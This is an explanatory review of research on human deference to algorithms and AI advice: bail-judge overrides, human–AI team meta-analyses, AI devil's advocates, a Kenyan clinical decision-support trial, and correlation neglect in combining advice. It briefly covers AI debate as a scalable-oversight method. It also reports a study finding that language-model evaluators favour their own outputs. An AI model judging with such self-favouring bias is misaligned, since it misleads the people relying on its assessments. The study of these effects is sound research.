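The evidence for deference is much older than modern AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians with simple statistical formulas at predicting outcomes such as who would succeed in training or return to prison. The formulas did about as well or better in all but one. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such comparisons and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Clinicians were substantially more accurate in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

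Meehl also gave the best-known exception. A formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. Later, with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, Meehl warned that clinicians who may override a formula find too many such exceptions, and so lose more correct predictions than they gain.

Most of these comparisons tested a person against a formula, so they don't show how well people do when they can see the formula's answer and overrule it.

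### Judges who override a risk score

The strongest study of real overrides, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), covers 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode it in 18% of cases, releasing 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detaining 12% of those it recommended releasing.

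It is difficult to work out whether the judge or the algorithm was right, because nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have behaved well if released. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they refuse. Best-case and worst-case assumptions about these missing outcomes tell us almost nothing, since they put the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm anywhere from 0% to 98%.

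Angelova and colleagues got round the problem because the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift. Their method has three steps:

1. Take all defendants at or below a given risk score. Some judges released nearly all of them and others released fewer. Plot each judge's misconduct rate against that judge's release rate, draw a line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. This estimates how often the whole group would have offended if released. For defendants at all scores together, the estimate was 14.7%.
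2. Repeat this for other cut-off scores. The results show what the misconduct rate would have been if the court had released defendants in the algorithm's order, from the lowest risk up, at any given release rate.
3. Subtract the algorithm's misconduct rate from each judge's, at that judge's own release rate.

A judge who is more lenient than the algorithm but ranks defendants in the same order gets a difference of zero. A positive difference means that the judge made worse choices about whom to release, so leniency alone does not count as poor prediction.

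On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The two groups used the information available to the algorithm in much the same way, so the difference probably came from how they used other information. After a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the weaker judges became more likely to detain low-risk people. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money. The better judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

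Wanting to do well did not clearly improve judges' decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova et al., 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct by defendants.

Defenders of challenge can point out that these judges had little chance to challenge anything. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. A committee that discussed a file properly might do better. But a court can't reserve overrides for its best judges, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to show reliably who was best.

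Angelova and colleagues summarise research in other fields, which is mixed but mostly supports deferring. Managers who often overrode a hiring test made worse hires. Most departures from a guideline on treating irregular heartbeats had no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, which may reflect expertise.

### What 106 experiments found

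*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper compares them using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, where 0.2 is considered small and 0.5 medium.

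| Comparison | Pooled effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in tasks of creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
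| The same, where people alone beat AI alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

The loan officer's result fits this pattern. People and AI together did outperform either alone, but mainly where people were better than the AI at the task. The gain in creative tasks was not statistically significant.

In one set of experiments, people used the same interface with an AI system that was 73% accurate at two different tasks. People alone were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, and people working with the AI were 69% accurate, four points below the AI alone. People alone were 81% accurate at identifying birds, and people working with the AI were 90% accurate, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust themselves. If so, people are least able to correct an AI system on tasks they do poorly, which are also the tasks where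 they most need its help.

Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence did not significantly change the results, which gives some reason to doubt that better explanations will make challenges more accurate.

Results varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any one workplace. The experiments also predate the models that people use in late 2026. In more than 95% of the systems, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision, which involves much less back-and-forth than questioning a current chatbot. If people still reduce accuracy when the AI is better at the task, improved models will increase the number of decisions in which this happens, because people will be better than the AI at fewer tasks.

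### Algorithm aversion

Some of this loss comes from people rejecting good advice. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. They called this "algorithm aversion". But other experiments have found "algorithm appreciation", in which people prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's.

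*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes software at an emergency call centre in Copenhagen that listened to calls and alerted the dispatcher when it detected a likely cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it had found more of the cardiac arrests than dispatchers did, and had found them faster. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts seem to have largely disregarded them, and they did not identify significantly more cases than dispatchers without alerts.

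This looks like under-reliance, though nobody has studied why it happened. The software gave no reasons and raised relatively many false alarms, each of which could have sent an ambulance to the wrong place, so some of the dispatchers' caution may have been sensible.

### Green's criticism of human oversight

Laws that require human oversight may not protect anyone if people are poor at catching a machine's mistakes. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, argues this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), a survey of 41 such policies. Green finds that the policies rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms, and that the evidence suggests people mostly can't.

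Green thinks that having an official sign off each decision not only wastes effort but also lets an agency defend a faulty or controversial tool by pointing to that official. The public gets a false sense of security, and when something goes wrong, people blame the official instead of the vendor or the managers who bought the tool. At the baker's lender, they would blame the committee for missing a wrong court record that it had about forty seconds to notice.

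Green proposes moving scrutiny from individual decisions to institutions, rather than having people follow the machine. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public could review both. Green agrees with half of the argument for deference, that people checking decisions one by one are a weak safeguard. But a tool that fails the review should not be making recommendations, and deferring to it would spread its errors.

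### Unusual cases, missing facts and responsibility

A model that is more accurate than a person on average can still be less accurate on some kinds of cases. Suppose 80 of the lender's 100 applicants are established businesses and 20 are new. The model could be right about 90% of the established businesses and 65% of the new ones, which gives the same 85 correct answers. An officer who is right 75% of the time in both groups should then decide the new businesses' applications. The lender would get 87 right, more than the model or the officer would alone, and no one would have to sense which recommendations look wrong. The lender would need enough past cases to measure accuracy in each group separately. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided the work in advance like this. The average effect was positive but far from statistically significant.

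It is also fair to reply that people may hold facts the system lacks, and the better bail judges seem to have benefited from such facts. But the weaker judges had extra information too, and it made their decisions worse. A fact the model lacks is therefore a reason to re-examine the recommendation, but whether to override it should depend on how well that fact predicts the outcome. The school contract plausibly predicts repayment, while a committee member's good impression of the baker may not.

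The demand that someone answer for the outcome would stand even if overrides never improved accuracy. Pozzi and colleagues argue that a doctor must be able to give a patient the reasons for a treatment, which is hard to do after deferring to an unexplained output. But putting a person in charge doesn't guarantee accountability. The economist Albright compared bail cases with and without algorithmic recommendations and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. One explanation is that judges expect less blame for a mistake when they have followed a recommendation.

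A lender can answer for its decisions without letting staff overrule the model whenever they disagree with it. The lender chose the model and set the 80% minimum, and it can give the baker a named person with the power to correct the court record and rerun the application.

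## The case for machines that argue the other side

A credit committee with fourteen more files to finish before lunch is unlikely to search hard for faults in a recommendation, and a member who finds one may keep quiet to avoid delaying the others. Some researchers would give the job of raising objections to an AI system, which can produce them in seconds and isn't under the same social pressure. If the recommendation were to refuse a baker's loan, the committee would read a case against refusal before making the decision itself.

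### Assigned and sincere dissent

A devil's advocate is a person or system assigned to argue against the view a group is settling on. The technique is much older than AI that can write arguments. In a 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments on the technique, the management researcher Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions when given a critique along with an expert's plan than when given the plan alone.

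Sincere disagreement seems to work better still. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups containing someone who really disagreed with groups in which someone only played that role. The groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions. People tend to argue less persuasively for a position they don't hold. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) notes that playing devil's advocate can also threaten a person's acceptance by the group.

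Using software as the devil's advocate removes the social risk, since nobody's career suffers if the committee resents it. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, hoped that a language model could also supply genuine opposing views. That is more doubtful, because a model told to object is also playing a role that everyone in the group knows was assigned.

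### How an AI devil's advocate works

Chiang and colleagues built four versions of an AI that argues the other side, for groups of three predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each member made a prediction alone, then saw the recommendation of a separate AI model called RiskComp. The group discussed the case in a text chat, each member gave a final answer, and the majority decided.

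Two versions of the advocate argued against RiskComp's recommendation, and two argued against the prediction that most members had made at first. These targets differ only when most members disagree with the AI. Suppose RiskComp recommended refusing the baker's loan, but two of the three people on the credit committee wanted to approve it. An advocate opposing the AI would argue for approval, while one opposing the majority would argue for refusal.

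They also had to choose when it would speak. The static versions posted three critiques of under 20 words each at the start of the discussion and then nothing more. The interactive versions processed every new message in three steps:

1. Classify the message as analysis of the case, a question to the group, or neither. Only analysis goes on to the next step.
2. Work out whether the analysis supports the position that the advocate has to oppose. If it doesn't, post nothing.
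3. Write one or two sentences challenging the member's reasoning, using the whole discussion so far as context.

Other systems time their objections differently. The one in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) scores each possible intervention from 0 to 100 for how much it would help, and posts the best one if it scores above 70. Dissent scores highly when members agree fast and nobody has objected. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler rule of one AI message after every eight turns, so that each of four members could speak about twice in between.

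Most of these advocates ask questions more than they make claims. Lee and colleagues chose questions because earlier research had found that they prompt more critical thinking than direct counterarguments. For example, an advocate that makes claims might tell the credit committee that the school contract makes the loan safe, while one that asks questions would ask how much of the monthly repayment the contract would cover. Someone would then read the contract to find out.

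### Effects on accuracy

Chiang and colleagues tested their four versions, plus a control with no advocate, on 350 people in 120 groups. Each group judged eight defendants. The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier offences out of RiskComp's training data. In the experiment, RiskComp was right about only 37.5% of such defendants, compared with 62.5% of the others.

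Only the interactive advocate that opposed RiskComp significantly raised accuracy. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or roughly six or seven percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about twice that gain (p = 0.047). The researchers compared four versions with the control, so one result this close to the usual cut-off of 0.05 could easily be luck.

The advocate also failed to help where groups most needed it. No version significantly reduced how often groups followed RiskComp when it was wrong, and the gain came mainly from the kinds of defendants that RiskComp's training data covered. Chiang and colleagues suggest this was because they gave the advocate RiskComp's recommendation but no information about its training data, so the advocate could not identify which recommendations were weakest.

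Members of the most accurate groups rated their own performance lower than members of any other condition did. They also considered their teammates' information less precise and less useful than members of the control groups did. A manager who judged the advocate by asking staff how the meeting went would probably switch it off.

Córdova and colleagues found a larger improvement with a newer model, GPT-5. They asked 138 groups of three strangers to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member held some facts that the others lacked, so a group could identify the best candidate only by pooling them. The AI system followed the chat and could summarise it, prompt quiet members or play devil's advocate, but it did not have the candidates' ratings. With the AI, 56.5% of groups unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 32.6% without it. The 56.5% figure was the same whether the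 AI wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

It is hard to say how much of this gain came from dissent, because no group received the devil's advocate without the summaries and prompts. A group also counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and groups with the AI system were much more likely to vote unanimously, so some of the improvement may have come from winning over a last holdout. Discussion may also have improved, since groups that shared one AI facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without one. On the credit committee, the equivalent would be getting the member who has seen the school contract to mention it.

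### Three seniors and a junior

Sometimes a group already contains a sincere dissenter who is afraid to speak. Lee and colleagues designed their experiment around this problem. They recruited 96 people in South Korea, formed 24 groups of four, and randomly assigned three members of each group to be seniors and one to be the junior. They told the juniors that their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation, although everyone eventually received the same amount.

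Each group used text chat to decide whom to promote to team leader and which contractor to hire. Written instructions steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bold one. Each group made one decision without AI and the other with one of two AI systems, and 12 juniors tried each system.

The first system posted its own counterarguments, phrased as gentle questions. The second did the same but also let the junior send it objections privately, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this channel. Lee and colleagues expected the channel to make juniors feel safer, since nobody else could tell which AI messages had started with them.

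| Juniors' average result | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI counterarguments and reworded private objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall experience of the decision process (1–7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Psychological safety (1–7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised (1–7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

Psychological safety here means feeling able to disagree without suffering for it. It barely changed when the AI made its own counterarguments, but juniors were more satisfied with the process and the outcome, and felt less marginalised. One said the AI's objections meant "I wasn't the only one who stood out from the group". Another said the AI's arguing made the atmosphere more fluid.

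The private channel had the opposite effect. Juniors who had it wrote about 23% more text than without AI, but no more messages, and the increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They also felt less safe, less influential and less supported by their teammates. The interviews suggest that juniors felt dismissed when seniors ignored an objection the juniors had written themselves, but lost nothing when the AI had generated it. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors also had to wait for the AI's next turn before their point appeared, and the discussion might have moved on by then.

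The experiment could not test whether dissent improved the decisions, because neither task had a correct answer. About 80% of the final choices matched the seniors' preference. The juniors' opinions came from an instruction sheet, and people with objections of their own and a real boss might value a private channel more. For most workplaces, these results still favour letting the AI raise its own objections and leaving people to voice theirs. Lee and colleagues would reserve rewording for groups where open dissent risks severe punishment, and let the sender approve the wording and timing.

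Too much dissent may also do harm. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* hypothesizes that moderate objections improve decisions and make people willing to keep using the AI, while excessive ones overload the group and worsen its mood. Nobody has yet established the point at which objections become excessive.

### Arguing with an agent about a design

Many decisions at work have no single right answer. Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, studied one such task with 45 design students, who each redesigned a website for reporting potholes, graffiti and similar problems to a city. After a first draft, 15 students reflected on their work unaided, 15 followed written instructions for thinking through conflicts between the people affected, and 15 received objections from an AI agent. The agent posted four,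 each from the point of view of someone the design might affect. The student could mark them as useful or not, and the agent then posted four more.

Students who faced the agent edited an average of 1.93 of their ideas afterwards, while those who reflected unaided edited 0.53. Students with the written instructions edited 1.60, which was not significantly different from the agent's group. Much of the benefit may therefore come from a good set of questions, which a lender could print on a card. The agent did seem to make objections easier to act on. After it pointed out that some older residents don't use computers, one student changed a chatbot meant to answer every question into one that passed people on to the city's call centre.

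The study relied on counts of changes and students' ratings of their own work, so we can't tell whether the designs got better. Several students said they felt more confident because the agent had "tested" their ideas. Han and Martelaro warn that designers may think such a test is enough, when it can't replace asking real residents. The students' confidence would be false certainty if residents had objections the agent didn't raise. Students could also close parts of their design to objections, and 11 of the 15 did so for ideas they had already chosen, such as using a chatbot. Han and Martelaro consider this control promising, but it could also let people protect the choices that most need questioning.

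### Two AI debaters and a human judge

A devil's advocate argues only one side, but in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges. They hoped this would let people supervise systems more knowledgeable than themselves, because exposing a false claim should be easier than defending one.

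In an encouraging early test, Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories that only the AI debaters could read (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, 2024). Judges who followed a debate were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for judges without one. Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate on real disputes, asking people to judge factual claims about COVID-19 (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 2025). Judges were about 10% more accurate after hearing two AI advisors on opposite sides than after hearing a single advisor. Those who were initially sceptical of mainstream science gained less.

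Debate may be less useful when the judge can read everything the debaters can. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues used weaker AI models as judges. Debate worked better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had seen a text that the judge had not, but results were mixed on other tasks. A credit committee could in principle read the baker's whole file, so it would gain most from a debate when it didn't have time to read it.

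AI critics can also work without a human judge. In *DEBATE* (2024), several AI agents scored the quality of machine-written text, with one assigned to criticise the others' arguments. This approach outperformed earlier automatic grading methods on two standard tests, but people who have to be persuaded may respond differently to a critic.

### Comments after the professional has decided

AI can also challenge a professional's judgment without answering first. The professional writes down a judgment before the software shows anything, so there is no machine answer to copy. The software then comments only if it detects a problem.

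Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool of this kind called AI Consult. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Whenever an officer finishes a part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the language model GPT-4o reviews the record so far. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell offers optional advice. The officer must acknowledge a red pop-up but can leave the decision unchanged. Penda had considered running the review only once the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then officers had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.

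*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians whom Penda had randomly assigned to work with or without AI Consult. Doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool then checked the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, and OpenAI staff helped write it.

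The comments had little effect at first. About 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, much the same as among the other clinicians, for whom the tool ran invisibly. Penda then appointed respected colleagues to promote the tool, coached people individually and showed clinicians how their figures compared with their peers'. Unresolved alerts fell to 20% of visits, while the rate in the other group stayed at 40%. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which was not statistically significant, and 13% afterwards. Faster software also contributed to these improvements.

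Fewer documented errors did not clearly make patients healthier. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the AI tool in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). Expert reviewers more often rated diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate when officers had the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Failures were so rare that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

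Fourteen days of follow-up may also be too short. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer named Njeri, who heard a whoosh through the stethoscope while examining an infant. Njeri credits AI Consult with helping to catch a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. If the defect had been missed, it might not have counted as a treatment failure two weeks later.

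### Ignored advice, false alarms and favouritism

People may ignore dissent from a machine, as some of the seniors in South Korea did. The Kenyan trial gives the best measure of how often this happens. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officer's response justified in only 28.4%. An acknowledgement button therefore does not ensure that anyone weighs the objection. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring each member of a group to write a short reply before the vote, but did not test this.

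False alarms are one reason people stop listening to an AI critic. In early tests, AI Consult issued red alerts whenever the patient's history lacked details that Penda's clinicians rarely had time to record, and Penda had to relax the rule. In the trial, the panel rated 4.2% of red alerts unsafe or inappropriate. Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) that their AI critic of computer code caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also invented some. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer invented ones.

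A devil's advocate raises far more false alarms than a reviewer like AI Consult, because it objects whether or not it has found a fault. Suppose the lender's model is right in 85 of 100 cases and the committee would otherwise always follow it. An advocate that opposes every recommendation would argue for the wrong answer 85 times. If it persuades the committee to reverse five of the 15 wrong recommendations and five of the 85 right ones, the committee is right no more often than before. RiskComp was right in only about 56% of the cases that Chiang and colleagues used, so opposing it was much less risky. As models improve, constant opposition will do more harm, and organisations will have more reason to prefer critics that object only when they find a fault.

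But those critics have to judge fairly, and AI models tend to favour their own work. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng asked models to judge summaries of news articles. The models tended to score their own summaries above others that human judges considered equally good. A critic with this bias could be harder on a loan officer's decision than on an equally sound one of its own.

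The first Penda study may contain an example. Korom and colleagues had both doctors and two OpenAI models grade the visits. The doctors' grades showed that AI Consult reduced treatment errors by 13%, while the models' grades showed reductions of 19% and 22%. The models may have graded more leniently because another OpenAI model had influenced the care, or they may have detected improvements that the doctors missed. Using a critic from a different developer would reduce the risk of leniency, though models from different developers can still share mistakes. The lender could also test a critic before relying on it by giving it past loan decisions with known outcomes, half made by officers and half by the model, and checking whether it objects to the officers' good decisions more often than to the model's.

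## When agreement between a person and a machine counts as evidence

The loan officer and the AI in the earlier example gave the same answer in 72 of 100 cases, and 66 of those answers were right. A shared answer was right 92% of the time, compared with 85% for the AI's answers overall. If the officer had instead looked at the AI's answer before opening each file and always accepted it, the two would have agreed in all 100 cases, and a shared answer would have been right 85% of the time, no more often than the AI's answer alone.

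A second opinion is worth only what it adds to the first. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this its marginal value, and subtract a penalty for the mistakes people make in using it. If the penalty is larger than the marginal value, the AI's help makes decisions worse. In one of their examples, a doctor counts the key test results twice because they don't realise that the AI's recommendation already takes them into account. A second opinion can also be worth more combined with the first than on its own. With a very rare disease, the doctor's observations and the AI's comparison with past patients might together justify treatment even if neither does alone.

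### Adding up evidence

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one answer over another. The school contract, which doubled the baker's odds of repayment in the earlier calculation, has a likelihood ratio of 2. The natural logarithm of this number, the log-likelihood ratio, is about 0.69. A positive value favours repayment, a negative one favours default, and zero favours neither.

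Logarithms are convenient because they let us add independent pieces of evidence. The baker's estimated 71% chance of repayment corresponds to log-odds of 0.90. Adding 0.69 for the contract gives 1.59, which converts back to 83%, as before.

That sum is correct only if the model had no data on the contract. If the lender's form had a field for contracts, the 71% would already reflect this one, and the committee would be approving the loan because it had counted the contract twice. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect: treating two opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. Before researchers applied the idea to AI advice, Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann showed in experiments that people make this mistake when they combine information from several sources.

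### How overlap can make good advice harmful

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, a paper from November 2026, work out how much damage this does. In their model, a person has to choose between two answers that are equally likely at the outset. The evidence is a pool of separate cues, some of which the person holds and some of which the AI holds. Five quantities determine how well the person does with the AI's advice:

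- τH, the person's capability, which is the total strength of the person's cues
- τA, the AI's capability, measured in the same way
- λ, the overlap, which is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already holds
- correlation awareness, which is how much of the overlap the person allows for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it)
- β, trust, which multiplies the weight the person would otherwise give the AI's evidence, so that 1 is full trust and 0.5 is half

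Someone working alone adds up the log-likelihood ratios of their cues and answers yes if the total is above zero. When yes is correct, the total varies from case to case around an average of τH, with a standard deviation of √(2τH). The average is therefore √(τH/2) standard deviations above zero, and the larger this number is, the less often misleading cues push the total below zero and lead the person to the wrong answer.

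The person's chance of being right is therefore Φ(√(τH/2)), where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below a point x standard deviations above its average. A person with τH = 2 is right 84.1% of the time. The same formula with τA in place of τH gives the AI's chance, which is 76.0% when τA = 1.

Now suppose the person trusts the AI fully and ignores any overlap, and so simply adds the AI's total to their own. The average of the combined total is τH + τA. If the two hold no cues in common, its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 2τH + 2τA. Shared cues are in both totals, so a misleading one does its damage twice, which adds another 4λτA to the variance. Dividing the average by the standard deviation gives

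accuracy = Φ[(τH + τA) ÷ √(2(τH + τA + 2λτA))]

With no overlap, the expression in the outer brackets is 3 ÷ √6, or 1.22, and accuracy rises to about 89.0%. With full overlap, it is 3 ÷ √10, or 0.95, and accuracy falls to 82.9%, below what the person achieved alone. This happens because the AI's cues are half of the evidence the person already had, and counting them again gives that half too much influence over the answer.

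The person also becomes more confident even though accuracy has gone down, which is false certainty. When the evidence is of average strength and points the right way, a person alone is 88% sure of the answer. After adding the AI's redundant advice, the same person is 95% sure.

### Why some distrust can protect

For other levels of trust, the AI's evidence enters the sum with a weight of β, and the formula becomes

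accuracy = Φ[(τH + βτA) ÷ √(2(τH + β²τA + 2βλτA))]

The table applies it to the same person and AI, and compares the results with those of someone who allows for the overlap correctly.

| Overlap | Ignores overlap, full trust | Ignores overlap, half trust | Allows for overlap correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.0% | 88.1% | 89.0% |
| 50% | 85.6% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| 75% | 84.1% | 84.6% | 84.6% |
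| 100% | 82.9% | 83.7% | 84.1% |

Half trusting the AI loses about a point when its evidence doesn't overlap with the person's, and gains almost as much when the evidence overlaps completely. A distrustful person still counts the shared evidence twice, but gives it less weight the second time. Telling people to trust an accurate AI more could therefore backfire if the AI mostly repeats what they already know.

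A more accurate AI can also make the person using it less accurate. Suppose the person already has all the cues the AI uses, and an upgrade raises the AI's accuracy from 58.8% to 71.8%. The person's accuracy when using the AI drops from 83.6% to 82.7%, because the upgraded AI gives them more evidence to count twice.

Kong and colleagues divide the possible combinations of capability and overlap into three regions: impairment, where the person alone is most accurate; complementarity, where the person and AI together are most accurate; and automation, where the AI alone is most accurate. For a person who is right 84.1% of the time, ignores overlap and trusts the AI fully, the AI's accuracy determines the region as follows.

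| Overlap | Impairment | Complementarity | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Never | Up to 89.8% | Above 89.8% |
| 75% | Below 76.0% | 76.0% to 86.5% | Above 86.5% |
| 90% | Below 81.4% | 81.4% to 85.0% | Above 85.0% |
| 100% | Below 84.1% | Only a tie, at 84.1% | Above 84.1% |

A person who correctly allowed for the overlap would never do worse than either they or the AI would alone, so the losses in this model come from how people use the advice. Trusting the AI less shrinks the impairment region, but the AI also overtakes the team sooner because the person wastes more of what a strong AI adds.

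Improving the AI doesn't necessarily reduce the overlap. If an AI picks up cues at random from a fixed pool, the expected overlap equals the share of the pool that the person holds. A loan officer who holds 60% of the cues about an applicant should expect a 60% overlap whether the AI is weak or strong. Kong and colleagues therefore suggest training AI systems to supply what people tend to miss.

The model leaves out a lot. Its two answers start out equally likely, but most loan applicants probably repay, and the impairment and automation regions are larger when one answer is more likely from the start. In the model, the AI conveys the exact strength of its evidence, which a bare "decline" does not. A person's trust and awareness are also the same in every case. The person never asks what the AI's answer is based on, although a committee that checked the list of inputs could discover some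 of the overlap.

### What people did with a chatbot's answers

Kong and colleagues estimated these quantities from ChatBench, an experiment in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The estimates come from workers who answered alone, stated their confidence, consulted either GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and answered again. The researchers excluded cases in which the AI didn't commit to an answer, which left 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers.

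Accuracy rose 21 points, from 61.2% to 82.4%. Yet the workers gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight a rational person would have (β = 0.285, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.32).

Double counting can't have hurt these workers much, because the estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. It was about 20% in mathematics, where people and AI systems probably follow similar steps, and close to zero in moral reasoning. The data show that workers allowed for at least some of the overlap, but are too imprecise to show how much.

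Workers with GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, and GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time, which puts GPT-4o in the automation region. Workers with Llama were right 79.5% of the time and Llama alone 78.7%, too close to tell apart. Kong and colleagues then simulated workers who, whenever they disagreed with the AI, picked the answer more likely to be right given their own confidence and the AI's record on that question. This raised accuracy with GPT-4o by 2.6 points but lowered it with Llama by 1.4. Kong and colleagues think the real workers did better with Llama because they could read its answers and judge the reasoning, which the simulation did not include.

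The estimate of a quarter may make the workers look less reasonable than they were. Kong and colleagues measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often it got the same question right in up to 50 attempts, a record the workers couldn't see. Someone who has seen one confident answer has good reason to give it less weight than someone who knows the AI got the question right 50 times out of 50.

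*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which radiologists made both mistakes at once. They gave AI predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent of their own information. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information about the patient did. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, it is best to give most cases to either a person or the AI alone, and few to a person assisted by AI.

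The radiologists received precise probabilities, but vaguer advice doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI gave a qualitative recommendation, and people still put weight on their own first assessment even though the AI was often more accurate.

### Second opinions from other people

A committee that isn't sure whether to believe the AI might ask another person. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested this with online workers who judged whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. An AI model classified every review, 15 of them correctly. In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants also saw the judgment of another worker who had read the review without seeing the AI's answer.

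Those second opinions made people less likely to follow the AI, both when it was wrong and when it was right. Accuracy did not change significantly. People took longer over their decisions and felt more confident in the correct ones. A second experiment, with 516 people, produced similar results whether the researchers attributed the second opinion to a person or to another AI.

One reason the second opinions didn't help more is that the workers who gave them judged independently but not always accurately. Lu and colleagues deliberately chose some workers who agreed with the AI in only about six of the 20 reviews. Since the AI was right about 15 of them, these workers can have been right about 11 at most, and much of their disagreement was with correct answers.

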